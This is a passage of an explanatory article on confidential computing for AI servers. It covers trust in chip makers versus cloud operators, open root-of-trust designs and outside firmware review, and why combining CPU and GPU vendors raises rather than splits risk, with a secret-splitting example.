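On Azure, the customer depends on a small hypervisor that Microsoft puts inside the VM. Microsoft has published the hypervisor's source code, but according to *Physical integrity*, nobody can match it to the running program. The customer must therefore trust both the chip maker and Microsoft, even though confidential computing was meant to remove the need to trust the cloud company.

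### Whether trust only moves

Customers of ordinary servers already trust the chip maker, because a back door in the processor would expose the doctor's prompt with or without a TEE. Adding a TEE removes most of the cloud operator's access but leaves this dependence on the processor. It also requires trust in the chip maker's keys and certificates, which an ordinary server does not need. For those, critics are partly right that confidential computing merely moves trust from the cloud company to the chip company.

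The usual reply to the objection is that the remaining parties are fewer, have more to lose and have less access to the data. The last reason is the strongest. A dishonest administrator at a cloud company already has access to the machine, while a dishonest engineer at Intel would still have to find a way to get the data. This advantage disappears with Nitro or Apple's own servers, where the same company designs the hardware and operates it.

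The argument that hardware vendors have more to lose is less convincing. Concern for reputation deters deliberate back doors better than it prevents mistakes, and AMD's use of a published example key went unreported for about seven years. China's guidance against the H20 does suggest that suspicion alone can hurt a chip maker, but customers have few alternatives, with two main suppliers of server CPUs for confidential VMs and one dominant supplier of GPUs.

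Trusting fewer parties also means that one failure can harm more customers. A corrupt administrator exposes the customers of one data centre, but a flaw in signature checking exposes customers on every cloud that uses the chip. For most organisations, exchanging frequent small risks for a rare large one is probably worthwhile, because stolen passwords and curious employees are much more common than attacks on chip firmware. Unmitigated Risk similarly calls the technology a significant improvement against likely threats and a partial one against a well-resourced attacker. It gives the messaging service Signal as an example of a real gain, because Signal uses SGX enclaves to match users' contacts without revealing who knows whom to its own servers.

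### Open designs and outside review

Publishing a design should help customers who have to trust it. OpenTitan, which Google helped found, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a smaller open design for a root of trust that a chip maker can build into a CPU or GPU. Both let outsiders read the code and circuits that start first and check everything that runs after them. If AMD's design had been open, a reviewer could have discovered its use of CMAC as a hash without extracting anything from a chip.

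But a root of trust is a small part of a processor. Caliptra does not encrypt the main memory, separate the caches or control which VM owns a page, and most of the recent attacks targeted those parts. Publishing a design also doesn't fix its weaknesses. Intel and AMD had openly documented their memory encryption method before TEE.fail exploited it. And nobody can tell from an open design whether the factory followed it or whether someone copied the keys.

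Researchers in the Trustless TEE Initiative are working on those two gaps. *Physical integrity* describes a signing chip that stores no key and instead regenerates it from tiny physical variations in its own silicon, which probing tends to destroy. There would be no factory copy to steal or demand. The project also includes work on inspecting finished chips without damaging them. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and a complete TEE still needs a feasibility study, so none of this will help a hospital soon. Someone would still have to certify that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip.

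Outside review of closed firmware is available now and has worked. Google's engineers found the flaw in AMD's signature check, and their joint review with Intel found flaws in TDX before any known attack on them. But Google is a large customer with its own specialists. A hospital cannot do such a review itself, so it needs a published report that identifies the exact firmware version by its hash, which the hospital's software can check against the attestation report. Each review covers only one version, so every update needs a new review, and delaying an update to wait for one leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched.

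### Why two vendors do not split the trust

An AI server often combines an Intel or AMD CPU with an NVIDIA GPU. The doctor's prompt is in plain text first in the CPU's protected area and then in the GPU, so a flaw in either one can be enough for an attacker to expose it.

Suppose a server contains chips from two vendors, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent. An attacker needs only one vendor to fail, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 3.96%, nearly double the risk with one vendor. If the attacker needed both to fail, the chance would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

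The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM holds the data before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM undermines the GPU's protection too. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the evidence from both the GPU and the CPU, so a customer who relies on its result trusts NVIDIA about Intel's chip as well. Running an independent verifier avoids relying on NVIDIA for that check, but doesn't protect against a flaw in the hardware.

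Apple requires attestation for its service on Google Cloud to trace back to two independent vendors. This makes forgery harder, because a forger needs two keys, but any chip that processes the data still holds it in plaintext.

To get the lower figure, a customer has to divide the secret itself. For example, XORing the four-bit key 1011 with a random number, 0110, gives 1101. One TEE on Intel hardware stores 0110, and another on AMD hardware, preferably with a different operator in a different country, stores 1101. Neither number by itself reveals anything about the key, so an attacker has to break both TEEs to recover it. This takes little computation and works well for storing the key to a model's weights. But when a server needs the key to decrypt the weights, the two parts have to be combined in one TEE, and security again depends on that machine.

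Multiparty computation would keep the parts separate even during the calculation. *Physical integrity* recommends combining it with TEEs where one government might compromise every machine within its reach, but acknowledges that it is slower and uses more network traffic. A hospital could accept these drawbacks for a few very sensitive calculations, but not for a chatbot that doctors use all day.

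Using hardware from different vendors helps more with detecting false answers than with keeping data secret. If two services run the same deterministic program on different vendors' hardware and one is honest, a difference between their results shows that something is wrong. Adding a third service improves the chance of catching an error. However, each added service that receives the whole prompt is another place where the prompt can leak.
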